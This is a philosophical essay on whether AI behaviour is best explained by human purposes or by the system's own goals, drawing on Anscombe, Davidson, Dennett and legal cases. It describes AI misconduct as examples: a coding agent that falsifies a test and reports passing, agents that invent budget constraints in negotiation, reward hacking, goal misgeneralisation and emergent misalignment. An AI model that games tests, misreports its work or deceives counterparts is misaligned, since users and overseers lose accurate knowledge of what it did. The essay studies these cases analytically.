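# Whose Intentions Explain What an AI System Does: Tool or Agent with Appetites of Its Own

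## Two ways to explain what a machine does

People explain what artificial intelligence systems do in two ways. One treats the system as a tool and explains its behavior by the purposes of the people who made it or use it, just as a carpenter's plans explain the blow of a hammer. The other treats the system as an agent with a goal of its own, like a dog that digs to reach a buried bone. The choice affects how people respond to a harmful act. Someone who blames a bad instruction will rewrite it, while someone who thinks the system was pursuing its own goal will expect the same trouble under the new wording. Philosophers studied both kinds of explanation long before there were computers, and most of the concepts come from their work.

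Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent (a language model connected to software that lets it read files, change them and run programs) a project with a bug and tells it to make the test suite pass. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. The agent finds the failing test and, without fixing the bug, changes the test's expected value to match what the faulty code produces. It then runs the suite again and reports that everything passes.

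Coding agents do behave like this. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists modifying or deleting tests among the known forms of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in training without completing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists related tricks, such as changing timeouts or the selection of tests instead of repairing the software, and describes an agent that acknowledges the constraint on it but writes to the test directory anyway. In the experiments of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), the instructions forbade the agent to modify the test file, and some of the files contained contradictory checks that no legitimate solution could pass. A second model then sorted 166 edits and commands from 42 runs that involved hacking. Its instructions defined a hack as code "whose purpose is to pass the tests"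 other than by a correct general solution. This definition is adequate for sorting edits, but it doesn't specify whose purpose is meant.

One explanation for why the agent edited the test is that the user asked for passing tests, and the edit produced them. On this view, the fault was in the request, which left out a requirement too obvious to mention, that the code should work. This explanation fits the programmer's case fairly well, but it fits much worse when the user has forbidden the edit.

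Another answer is that the behavior came from training. Developers had the model attempt many such tasks and strengthened whatever behavior earned a high score. The score came from running tests, and *Coding or Cheating?* points out that passing tests only approximates a correct fix. Training therefore reinforces a trick that passes the tests just as it would reinforce a real solution. This explains how the model came to behave this way without assuming that it wished for anything.

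A third answer is that the agent wanted the tests to pass. This is compatible with the other two, since a request or a history of reward may have produced the want. But to be more than a figure of speech, it has to add something to them, most obviously the prediction that an agent that wants passing tests should work towards them in situations that neither the request nor the training covered.

### Reasons, causes and functions

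An intentional explanation accounts for an act by the goal it served and the beliefs that made the act seem a way to reach that goal. "The agent edited the test because it wanted the suite to pass" is an explanation of this kind. In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Her full definition, which O'Brien quotes in *Actions and questions*, specifies that this sense of "Why?" asks for a reason for acting. Many true answers to "Why?" give no such reason. A man who knocks a cup off the table because a noise startled him can name the cause, but he had no reason for knocking it off.

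The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* sorts the possible answers to the question "Why are you doing that?" The answer "I didn't know I was doing that" shows that the act was not intentional under that description. An answer that mentions something still to come, such as "to end the war", shows that the act was intentional. "No reason" also shows this, because the person accepts the question and just has no further reason to give.

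The words "so described" matter because one act has many descriptions. In Anscombe's example, a man working a pump moves his arm up and down, operates the pump, fills the water supply of a house, and, since the water contains poison, poisons the people inside. He does all of these intentionally, and each later description gives the reason for the one before. He may also throw a shadow on the rock behind him, but he does not do that intentionally.

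The test-editing agent fits the same pattern. It changes a few characters in a file, which alters the expected value, makes the suite pass, and so gives the user a false impression of the code. That false impression might be the purpose of the edit or only a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) uses a variant of the pump example to separate the two: a man who keeps pumping for his wages after learning of the poison does poison the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires its harm. So an agent may register that its report will mislead without having that as its goal.

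Asking a language model why it did something does not settle how to explain what it did. The model will readily answer, but its answer is more text from the same model and may not match what produced the action. Even for people, Anscombe did not treat a speaker's account as decisive. She ridiculed the idea that a bomber could make the deaths below him accidental by directing his thoughts elsewhere. She also discussed intention in animals, which cannot say why they act.

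The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that the reason for which someone acts has two parts, a favourable attitude towards acts with some feature and a belief that this act has that feature. For the coding agent, these would be an attitude in favour of acts that make the suite pass and a belief that changing the expected value will do so. Both are needed to explain the edit, because an agent with no interest in the suite would have no reason to change the file, and one that believed the test file was irrelevant would look elsewhere.

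Davidson added that the pair must cause the act. An employee may have a good reason for arriving late (she would like to annoy her manager) but arrive late only because the train broke down, in which case she did not act on that reason. Anscombe denied that the tie between an intention and the act that carries it out is causal. For her, an intentional explanation shows an order among the things a person does, each for the sake of the next. If Davidson is right, an investigator needs evidence that the edit fits the goal of passing tests, and also grounds for thinking that something in the system plays the part of that goal and caused the edit. On Anscombe's view, the explanation depends more on how the system's conduct as a whole is organised.

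Either way, an intentional explanation differs from a physical one, which would trace the edit through electrical signals in the computer without mentioning tests. It also differs from an explanation by function, though the two are easier to confuse because both involve purposes. A smoke alarm sounds in order to warn the household, but that purpose belongs to the people who designed and installed it, and nothing in the alarm needs to represent a fire or favour anyone's escape. The two explanations also treat mistakes differently. If burnt toast sets off the alarm, the alarm has done its job badly, but a person who runs out of the house because the toast made them believe there was a fire is acting reasonably on a false belief.

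### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, turned these kinds of explanation into strategies for predicting what a thing will do next. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined someone trying to predict a chess computer's moves while playing against it. From the physical stance, the player would work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible only in principle. From the design stance, the player would assume that each part performs its function and trace the program step by step. By 1971, the best chess machines were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The player therefore falls back on the intentional stance, which treats the machine as having goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), constraints (the rules) and information about the board, and asks what the most rational move would be.

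Design-stance predictions fail when a part malfunctions, and only the physical stance lets us predict the malfunction. Intentional predictions also fail when the design is poor, because in making them we assume that the machine will find the best move. Dennett thought the intentional stance worth adopting when there is reason to expect good design and little hope of predicting the machine any other way.

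A thermostat hardly qualifies by that standard. Anyone who knows that it closes a switch below a set temperature can already predict everything it will do, so talk of wanting adds nothing. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* illustrates such talk with a thermostat that closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise the temperature.

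If a rat can see a cat by one hole and cheese by another, nearly everyone will predict that it will go to the cheese. Dennett, whose own example was a mouse, noted that this prediction requires only the assumption that the animal sees both things, wants to eat and wants to avoid danger, and no knowledge of its training or of maze experiments. Bennett explains why it is useful to talk this way. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. Saying that it is looking for food shows what these behaviours have in common that they do not share with the rest of its behaviour, which a purely physiological account is unlikely to do. The thermostat has only one movement and one trigger, so it has no varied behaviours for such an explanation to group together.

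The coding agent is much more like the chess program and the rat than the thermostat. Its developers cannot work out its next command from the billions of numbers that make up the model, but an observer who assumes it is trying to get the test suite to pass can often guess what it will attempt. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay, argues on similar grounds that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining what language models do. The essay also points out that the field already uses cognitive words, especially "machine learning". This is a weaker argument, because the way engineers talk is poor evidence about the things they build.

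Successfully predicting an agent's behaviour with the intentional stance does not settle whether the agent is a tool, however. Under Dennett's definition, an intentional system need not really have beliefs and desires, as long as crediting it with them helps to explain and predict its behaviour. He called the decision to adopt the stance pragmatic, and said the same person could take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it. The intentional stance can help predict what both the chess program and the rat will do, but their goals have different sources. The program's goals come from its programmers and the rules of chess, while Dennett based an animal's desires on what it needs to survive and reproduce. He called the computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because the computer, unlike any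 animal, is a machine for playing chess.

Is there a further fact about what the agent wants? Dennett's *True Believers* describes two opposed views of belief, which can also be applied to desire. A realist thinks that whether someone has a particular belief is an objective matter of what is inside him, like whether he has a particular virus, and that outsiders can guess it well or badly. An interpretationist thinks it is more like whether he has style. A realist about the coding agent's desires will want to look inside the model. An interpretationist will ask how well attributing a desire to the agent makes sense of its conduct, and may accept that some cases have no sharp answer.

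### Tools and appetites

The contrast between tool and animal goes back to Aristotle. In the *Politics* he counted both lifeless things such as a ship's rudder and living ones such as the lookout at the bow as tools, because both serve the helmsman's work. He also imagined shuttles that wove by themselves, either on command or by anticipating what their owner needed. Such a shuttle would still be a tool, even with no hand on it, because it would be doing someone else's work. His most notorious living tool was the slave, who had desires of his own. Something can therefore be used as a tool and still have appetites, so proof that an AI system serves its users would not show that it has none.

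What moves an animal, Aristotle argued in *On the Soul*, is appetite. Thought by itself moves nothing, and an animal sets out towards something only because that thing attracts it. He used the word broadly enough to cover rational wishes as well as hunger and thirst. Present-day discussions need finer distinctions:

- A goal is an outcome around which a thing organises its behaviour, and the thing need not care about it.
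- A desire is a state that favours an outcome and, together with beliefs, inclines its holder to bring that outcome about.
- An intention is a commitment to doing something, which is more than having a desire that happens to be the strongest.
- An appetite, in the sense that matters here, is a standing state that makes an outcome attractive to the system itself, varies with the system's condition and moves it to act unprompted, as hunger does, though theories differ over what produces that attraction.

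The agent that edits the test plausibly has a goal in the first sense. That goal may come entirely from people, just as the meaning of ink marks comes from writers and readers. Philosophers call such meaning derived, and they call meaning that a thing has on its own original. Saying that the agent has an appetite for passing tests is a much stronger claim, because it means the agent is drawn to passing them without being asked.

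### How a language-model agent is made and run

People's purposes can enter such an agent at every stage of its making and use. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust a large network of numbers until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing. The people who wrote those texts were explaining, selling, arguing and fixing bugs, and the model learns to continue text that carries such purposes. The developers then train the model by reward. They set it tasks, score its attempts and adjust the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* describes how developers usually build coding tasks from bugs that programmers reported and fixed in public projects. The model starts from an old version of the project, and its reward depends on tests that fail on that version and pass after the fix. These tests capture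 the developers' purpose only in part. A company that builds a product on the model then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user input, and the user adds a request. Finally, whoever sets up the surrounding software decides which tools the model gets and whether it can write to the test files. The model writes out a command, the software executes it and returns the result as more text, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or the software halts it.

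## Tracing an act to designers, operators and users

Before anyone credits an AI system with a goal, it makes sense to check whether some person's goal already explains what the system did. Besides the developer and the user, there is usually an operator, the company that builds a product on the model and writes its system prompt. An investigator can start with the user, where the evidence is easiest to get, and work back:

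1. Did the user request the act?
2. Did the operator's instructions require it?
3. Did the developer specify it, in written rules or in the examples it trained the model on?
4. Did training produce it without anyone wanting it?

An investigator can quickly read the user's message and get the system prompt from the operator, but outsiders rarely see the developer's training data or scoring rules. If nobody wanted the behaviour, no document will record it. An investigator who blames training therefore does so mostly by ruling out other explanations, and should be less confident in that conclusion. Experiments can help. For instance, the investigator can change the wording of the request to see whether the behaviour goes away.

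### The edited test

The user told the coding agent to "make the test suite pass", and the agent changed a test's expected value so that faulty code would pass. The instruction described a result that the agent could reach by either repairing the code or tampering with the test, and the user probably never thought about tampering. If the user had instead written "the new output is right, so update the tests", as programmers sometimes do when they have changed a program's behaviour on purpose, the edit would have been exactly what they requested.

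The operator's system prompt may not mention test files, or it may forbid the agent to touch them. It may also unintentionally push the agent to edit them. An operator who writes "never finish with failing tests" and "never ask the user for help" leaves the agent no honest option when it cannot find the bug. That operator did not require the edit, but a better prompt might have prevented it.

The developer specified a score, which came from running tests, and probably never wrote down that the agent should falsify them. Specifying a score doesn't mean asking for everything that raises it, just as a school that pays teachers by exam results isn't asking them to leak the exam papers.

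That leaves training, which rewards the trick as readily as an honest repair. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback may reward language-model agents for appearing correct instead of for completing the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems trained on feedback became better at persuading the people who judged their answers, but were correct no more often. The people who gave that feedback presumably did not want the systems to make wrong answers more persuasive.

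The request, the system prompt and the scoring can all contribute to one edit, so it helps to ask all four questions even when the first looks promising. The wording of the request explains a good deal if the agent stops editing tests once the user adds that the code must actually work, and much less if the agent keeps editing them after the user has forbidden it.

### One act under several descriptions

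Anscombe's man at the pump intentionally poisoned the household but did not intentionally throw a shadow on the rock, although he did both with the same movements. Her point was about a person's own acts, but it also applies to what people want a machine to do. In one edit, the coding agent changed a value in a file, made the test suite pass and hid a bug. The user wanted it to make the suite pass but not to hide a bug. We therefore can't say whether people wanted what the agent did until we choose a description of it. The most useful description is usually the one in the complaint, which in the programmer's case is that the agent hid a bug.

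With the description settled, the tracing can come out in three ways:

- People wanted this act. The user asked the agent to update the tests, and it updated them.
- People wanted the end but not these means. The user wanted a passing suite, but not by way of a falsified test.
- People caused the act but wanted neither the act nor the end it served.

The edited test belongs under unwanted means, even if the user had forbidden the edit, because the user still wanted the test suite to pass. Human purposes explain why the agent was working on the tests, but not why it chose the forbidden way to make them pass.

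*The Phantom Agent*, a law article by Gervais and Nay (2026), reports a similar case. Two AI agents negotiated a software licence in 100 simulated sessions, one told to minimise cost and the other to maximise revenue. The agents invented budget ceilings and claimed cost constraints that were not in their objectives. Someone who wants a cheap licence may not want the agent to make false claims to get it. But some clients expect a negotiator to bluff, and for them the bluff would count as an act they wanted. Gervais and Nay add that the coding agent Claude Code designed and ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation with little human steering, so the results are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

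Suppose instead that the user had only asked the coding agent to explain how the program worked, and it edited the failing test anyway. No one would have wanted it to make the tests pass on that occasion. The developer's training would have caused the edit, but no person's purpose would explain it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the best-known case of this kind, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places, it still dodged the obstacles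 competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them towards something other than what its designers trained it to pursue. Langosco and colleagues gave a formal way to distinguish this from plain incompetence, such as getting stuck. They compare how probable the agent's path is under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the probability is averaged over all the rewards it might be pursuing, with more weight on those that seem likelier beforehand. The second is that the agent is following a fixed rule for moving that has no goal behind it, and the probability is averaged in a similar way over such rules. A system misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more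 probable under the first assumption than under the second.

Langosco and colleagues tested this method in a small grid of squares. One path led competently to where the goal had been during training. By their calculation, it was millions of times more probable as the pursuit of some goal than as rule-following without one. Another path came from a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random once off it, and they classed that policy as having no goal. They acknowledge that the method soon becomes impractical in large environments, so they relied on further experiments for CoinRun itself.

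The agent might have been running to the wall or simply running right. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. Like many game-playing agents, this one had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward to expect. The critic's estimate, however, peaked just before the wall. The designers had wanted the agent to go for the coin, but across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate.

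A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), cautions that when interpreting the scores, one should remember that an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, because the coin tends to lie in its path. The standard agent did only 3.63% better than such a baseline, and the paper tentatively attributes even that small gain to skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The CoinRun agent's failure has a different source from the coding agent's edited test. Langosco and colleagues point out that when a reward is badly chosen, the system behaves in an unintended way and still scores highly, as the coding agent did. The CoinRun agent scored poorly on the reward it was trained on, and that reward was the right one, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals* (2022) replicated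 the result.

The researchers designed these experiments to demonstrate such a failure, which explains why they moved the coin but not why the agent ran right. Imagine a second team that wanted an agent to run to the end of the level and rewarded it for getting there. In the training levels the coin was always at the end, so that team would have given the same reward at the same moments and trained the same agent. Since the agent would run right whichever team had built it, neither team's purpose can explain why it ran right instead of going for the coin. The explanation has to come from the training levels and from what was easier to learn in them.

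### Language models that learned the wrong lesson

Similar things happen with language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an early case in which researchers gave Gopher, a language model, expressions to evaluate and let it ask for the values of any variables. Even when an expression contained no variables, Gopher asked a redundant question. It had learned to always ask something, although the researchers intended it to ask only when it needed information.

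A newer case is emergent misalignment. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on one narrow subject can leave a model misaligned across many others, and lists this alongside goal misgeneralisation as a way models generalise unexpectedly. Some of the training sets that produce the effect contain harmful advice or examples of reward hacking, so the misalignment is perhaps unsurprising. Others contain only unpopular aesthetic tastes. A company that fine-tuned a model on such tastes and got a broadly misaligned one would have caused the misbehaviour without wanting it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

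Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence of a goal than CoinRun is. The CoinRun agent headed for the same place in level after level, so its goal is easy to state. "Broadly misaligned" covers many kinds of bad answer, which need not share an aim. Emergent misalignment shows that training can produce behaviour nobody chose, but showing that the behaviour has a goal would take more evidence.

### Responsible without having wanted it

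When no person's intention explains an act, it can seem that no person is to blame for it. Philosophers call this worry the responsibility gap, a name from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias. He argued that programmers cannot control or foresee everything a learning machine will do, which makes it hard to hold them responsible for its actions.

But responsibility depends on what people caused, could have foreseen and could have prevented, as well as on what they wanted. Gervais and Nay point to the law on animals. Because animals pursue goals and adapt to circumstances, lawmakers have placed the risk on owners and keepers, for instance through strict liability for an animal's known dangerous tendencies. A dog that kills a neighbour's hens acts for its own reasons, but its owner may have to pay for the hens despite never wanting them dead.

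The people who train AI systems can also do something to prevent these failures. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared training methods in grid worlds and found that a standard one still produced the failure, while methods that select training levels by regret (roughly, how far the agent falls short of the best possible result) were more robust, though not perfect. A developer who could have varied the training but did not bother bears some responsibility for the failure, whatever the developer wanted.

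A developer that releases a coding agent knowing that it falsifies tests cannot call the falsified tests an accident. It resembles the man who learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping for his wages. The developer still does not want falsified tests, and its wishes still do not explain why the agent falsifies them.

### The case that human goals are always enough

Some writers hold that human goals explain everything an AI system does, or at least everything that matters. Popa makes the most developed argument for this view in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Popa accepts that some systems are autonomous, in that they pursue goals under changing conditions and can even set their own. But engineers who describe such systems seldom specify whose goals these are. According to Popa, people set the main goals when they design the system, and any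 goals it sets for itself are sub-goals that serve the main ones. An animal's goals of survival and reproduction, by contrast, do not come from anyone's research programme. An AI system may therefore have a minimal kind of agency, but the goal it follows belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved it.

Popa's main example is a program that monitors people's mental health and, when the signs are ambiguous, overestimates the risk of self-harm. The software's workings alone cannot explain this caution. We also need to know that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa also takes up two of Matthias's cases. In one, a toy robot learns to run around the apartment and injures a child. Popa argues convincingly that running around was part of entertaining the child, as the designers wanted, but broke a safety norm they should have built in. In the other, a Mars rover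 that has learned its own ways of exploring falls into a hole. The fall defeats the rover's purpose, and Popa expects its engineers to take responsibility and improve the design.

The CoinRun agent is harder to fit into Popa's account. Running right began as a way of getting the coin, so it looks like one of Popa's sub-goals. But a sub-goal should lapse when it stops serving the main goal, and the agent kept running right after it had passed the coin. The difficulty is clearer in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which took a key, and trained it in settings with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a means of opening chests, but the agent kept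 doing it when it no longer helped.

Popa could reply that the agent failed at the designers' goal, like the rover in its hole, and that the designers should train it better. This is right about responsibility but leaves too much of the behavior unexplained, because an agent that stood still would have failed at the same goal. To predict that this agent would go after spare keys, an observer has to mention keys, and the designers did not want spare keys. It does not follow that the agent wanted them. Perhaps neither did, and settling that requires an account of what makes a goal a system's own.

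In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) defends a broader version of the tool thesis against the historian Yuval Harari, who had called AI an agent rather than a tool. Margaryan takes agency to require forethought, intentionality and the capacity for self-regulation and self-reflection, and holds that machines currently lack these. On this view, a person uses an AI tool to reach an outcome set by their own purposes. Much of the essay concerns how people ought to build and govern AI, and Margaryan says that it should remain firmly under human control. That may well be good policy, but it cannot explain the behaviour of a system that is not under such control.

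Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and that their results come mainly from design decisions. He attributes unplanned emergent behaviour to complex randomness or error. He also notes that manufacturers modify systems that do not fulfil their purposes, and takes this as a sign that the systems are tools.

"Random" is a poor description of an agent that went through the wall 114 times out of 114. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents behaved consistently when they repeated the training from different random starting points. "Error" is accurate, since the designers wanted something else, but the word does not distinguish an agent that blunders about from one that heads efficiently for the wrong place. Modifying an agent does not show that it has no aims, just as retraining a dog that misbehaves does not show that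 the dog has none.

The tool thesis explains an AI system's act well when people wanted the act itself, and fairly well when they wanted only the goal it served. When they wanted neither, defenders of the thesis cannot explain the act by anyone's purpose, though they can still name the people who ought to answer for it and deny that the machine has a mind.

### How courts and legal scholars do the tracing

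Courts have to trace the acts of machines to people whether or not philosophers agree about them. A clear example is the majority judgment in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but overlooked a program that placed most of the exchange's routine buy and sell orders, which left few orders on the exchange. Its software then classed two customers as at risk of being unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.

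The seller was a trading program owned by a company called B2C2. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, about 250 times the market rate, to use when it had too few orders to work from. In 13 trades, B2C2 received some 3,092 Bitcoin for about 309 Ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were not binding because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known, or should have known, of the mistake.

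No human at either company had known about the trades as they happened, so the judges turned to Boonen's state of mind. They asked whether, when he programmed the software, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept such an offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. Boonen had wanted the program to keep running when orders were scarce and to protect B2C2 if a trade went through at the fallback price, which he thought unlikely. B2C2 therefore won on the contract claim, although the court reversed a separate finding of breach of trust.

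In Anscombe's terms, Boonen intended the program to quote 10 Bitcoin in a thin market but did not intend it to exploit a mistaken buyer, even though the same quotation did both. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* notes that the trial court considered only what the programmer knew while writing the software, whereas the appeal court would also consider what he learned up to the time of the contract.

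This method depended on the program being deterministic, a fact the judges stressed. The same input always gave the same output, and the program could not develop responses of its own. Boonen had written the rule that set the price, so his reasons for writing it were good evidence of what the price was for. Nobody writes the corresponding rule in a trained agent. If such an agent had learned to exploit mistaken buyers because doing so earned reward, its programmer might have wanted only good trades, and the court would not discover the practice by asking what the programmer intended.

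Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose to avoid this problem by making liability depend less on intention. They hold that present AI programs have no intentions as humans do, and they worry that companies could escape liability by handing work to machines that cannot have a guilty mind. Courts already have two ways of dealing with actors whose intentions are missing or hard to know. They can treat the actor as if it had intended the consequences, as they do when someone acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain, or they can ignore intentions and compare the conduct with a standard such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would have courts do both, presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions and holding the people who design, maintain and use it to objective standards.

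Ayres and Balkin give the example of a language model that invents crimes when asked about someone's criminal history. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about the model, and compare it to a defectively designed product instead. One company may have trained the model, another fine-tuned it and a third offered it to the public, and each would owe a duty that fits its role. A user who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, and publishes the result, does have an intention, and the law should treat it as malice. Courts consider a human speaker's state of mind partly so that fear of liability does not silence honest people. Ayres and Balkin argue that this looser standard should not extend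 to programs, which have no such liberty to protect.

Gervais and Nay think that legal intent has never had much to do with minds, and that people who flatly deny machine intention underestimate this. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case they discuss, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed it was a joke, but the court held him to what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. On this account, courts impute intent for a purpose, whether to decide which agreements bind, to apportion blame or to trigger stricter duties. They could impute it to an AI system's conduct for similar purposes, and people would still bear the liability.

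Gervais and Nay list five factors that would favour doing so: how much initiative the system shows, whether it persists towards an objective, whether its makers designed it to invite reliance, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. They then divide responsibility among developers, deployers, the integrators who build the system into a workflow, and users. An investigator's questions cover largely the same parties, but in the reverse order.

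Only initiative and persistence are much help in explaining what caused the system's behaviour, and even persistence can mislead. In another of their experiments, an agent had to build a working server while the software around it kept failing. It never changed the objective in 50 trials. Courts do infer purpose from this kind of behaviour, as Gervais and Nay say. But the objective came from the experimenters' instructions, so the persistence could equally come from a tool doing what its user asked or an agent with a goal of its own. The other three factors concern reliance, proof and danger, which are good reasons for a court to treat conduct as intentional but aren't evidence of its cause. Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law, even though its cause would be the same in both cases.

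## Deciding what makes a goal the system's own

The agent that collected useless keys was not serving its designers' purposes, but that doesn't show it had a goal of its own, since a flood doesn't serve anyone's purposes either. Philosophers have proposed several standards for when a goal belongs to the system that pursues it, and these give different answers even for ordinary machines. The differences are easiest to see with a thermostat, a program trained to play a game, and a language-model agent like the one that edited the test.

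### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers use the word intentionality for the way wishes, thoughts and words are about things. If a diner wants soup and a waiter writes "soup" on a slip, the philosopher John Searle would say that the diner's wish has intrinsic (or original) intentionality, because it is about soup however anyone interprets it. The slip has only derived intentionality, because the marks mean soup only since people use them that way. A fire that we call "hungry" for air has neither kind, and we are only talking as if it were hungry.

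Searle held that a computer is like the slip. It handles symbols by their shape, according to rules, and does not need to understand them. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, summarises a later version of his argument, which holds that physics alone does not make any process symbolic. Observers interpret the process as handling symbols, which gives it derived intentionality at most. If that is right, a machine's goals are derived from people.

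Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies a version of this standard to language models. If someone thinks there is a dog in a yard, the thought is about a dog for that person, who is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. Their training captures which text tends to follow which, and he argues that nothing in the training objective concerns meaning or truth. When a model runs, the software usually draws the next fragment of text at random from a range of likely ones, and a random draw is not a choice. In his view, models that write out several lines of reasoning and pick one are not choosing either, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score without recognising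 any reason as a reason.

Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent that can commit itself to an act and regard it as its own. A dog can want a bone without making such commitments, so someone could agree with Keshet about responsibility and still think a language model has goals. Only his claim that the model's states mean nothing to the model itself is relevant to whose goal explains the edited test.

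That claim is less secure for a coding agent than for a model that has only learned to predict text. Keshet writes that developers use sampling only when the model runs, not in training, but training by reward consists largely of scoring the model's own sampled attempts. He also argues that a system trained on text relates its symbols only to other symbols. A coding agent's commands at least run a real program, which passes or fails, although the agent receives the result as more text. Keshet replies to functionalists, who identify mental states by their causal roles, that matching inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about the roles that states play inside the system.

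The greatest difficulty with Searle's standard is that investigators have no way to tell whether a system meets it. He thought brains produce intrinsic intentionality through their biology, but nobody has identified the biological powers responsible. And if a machine could behave exactly as a person does and still have only borrowed goals, no behaviour could show that the machine's goals were its own.

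The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker gave a more specific reason for denying intentions to machines, which Berkich (2018) sets out and answers in *Machine Intentions*. On Baker's early view, to intend something is to think approvingly "I shall do it". This takes a first-person perspective, which no amount of third-person information can supply. Oedipus, for example, could demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he was talking about himself. Berkich replies that the requirement is too strict even for people, since a caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger has no time to think "I shall climb this tree". On Davidson's account, he needs only a favourable attitude and a belief that together cause the climb in the right way. Baker herself later allowed that a dog reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself. It digs in a particular place because it wants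 the bone and believes the bone is there. If so, a machine's lack of self-consciousness would not be enough to show that it has no goals.

### A robot built for someone else's purposes

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argued that people have no original intentionality either, so lacking it does not set machines apart. He began with an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters. When a coin of the right size and weight goes in, the machine enters a state that means, roughly, "this is a quarter". For a time, the United States struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same metal stock as the quarter, and standard vending machines could not distinguish the two coins. Dennett argued that if a Panamanian company picks the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the same state now means "this is a quarter-balboa" and a real quarter counts as a slug, even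 though nothing inside the machine has changed.

Searle could agree, because he also holds that a vending machine has only derived intentionality. The vending machine example also shows why purposes borrowed from its builders explain so little about the CoinRun agent. The agent's internal states would have meant different things to the two teams that might have built it, but it would have run to the right whichever team built it.

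Dennett then asked his readers to imagine a far more capable machine. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. A fixed shelter could not get out of the way if somebody built a road through it, so he builds a giant robot to carry the capsule. With its owner unconscious, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and plan for itself. It may meet other robots with the same mission and have to work out whether to cooperate with them. From its ultimate goal of keeping its owner alive it derives further goals, some of which may take a century to carry out. Another robot might talk it into giving up its mission.

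Searle holds that the robot only acts as if it were planning, because its purposes come from its owner. But the British biologist Richard Dawkins described living bodies in similar terms, as survival machines that natural selection has shaped to carry genes into the future. If the robot's goals are derived because it exists to protect its owner, human goals seem to be derived from genes in the same way, and genes cannot think. Dennett accepted this conclusion. In *Postscript, 1994* he wrote that he was surprised philosophers had dismissed it as too radical when the biology behind it was uncontested. He was right about the biology, but his critics could accept it and still reject his conclusion.

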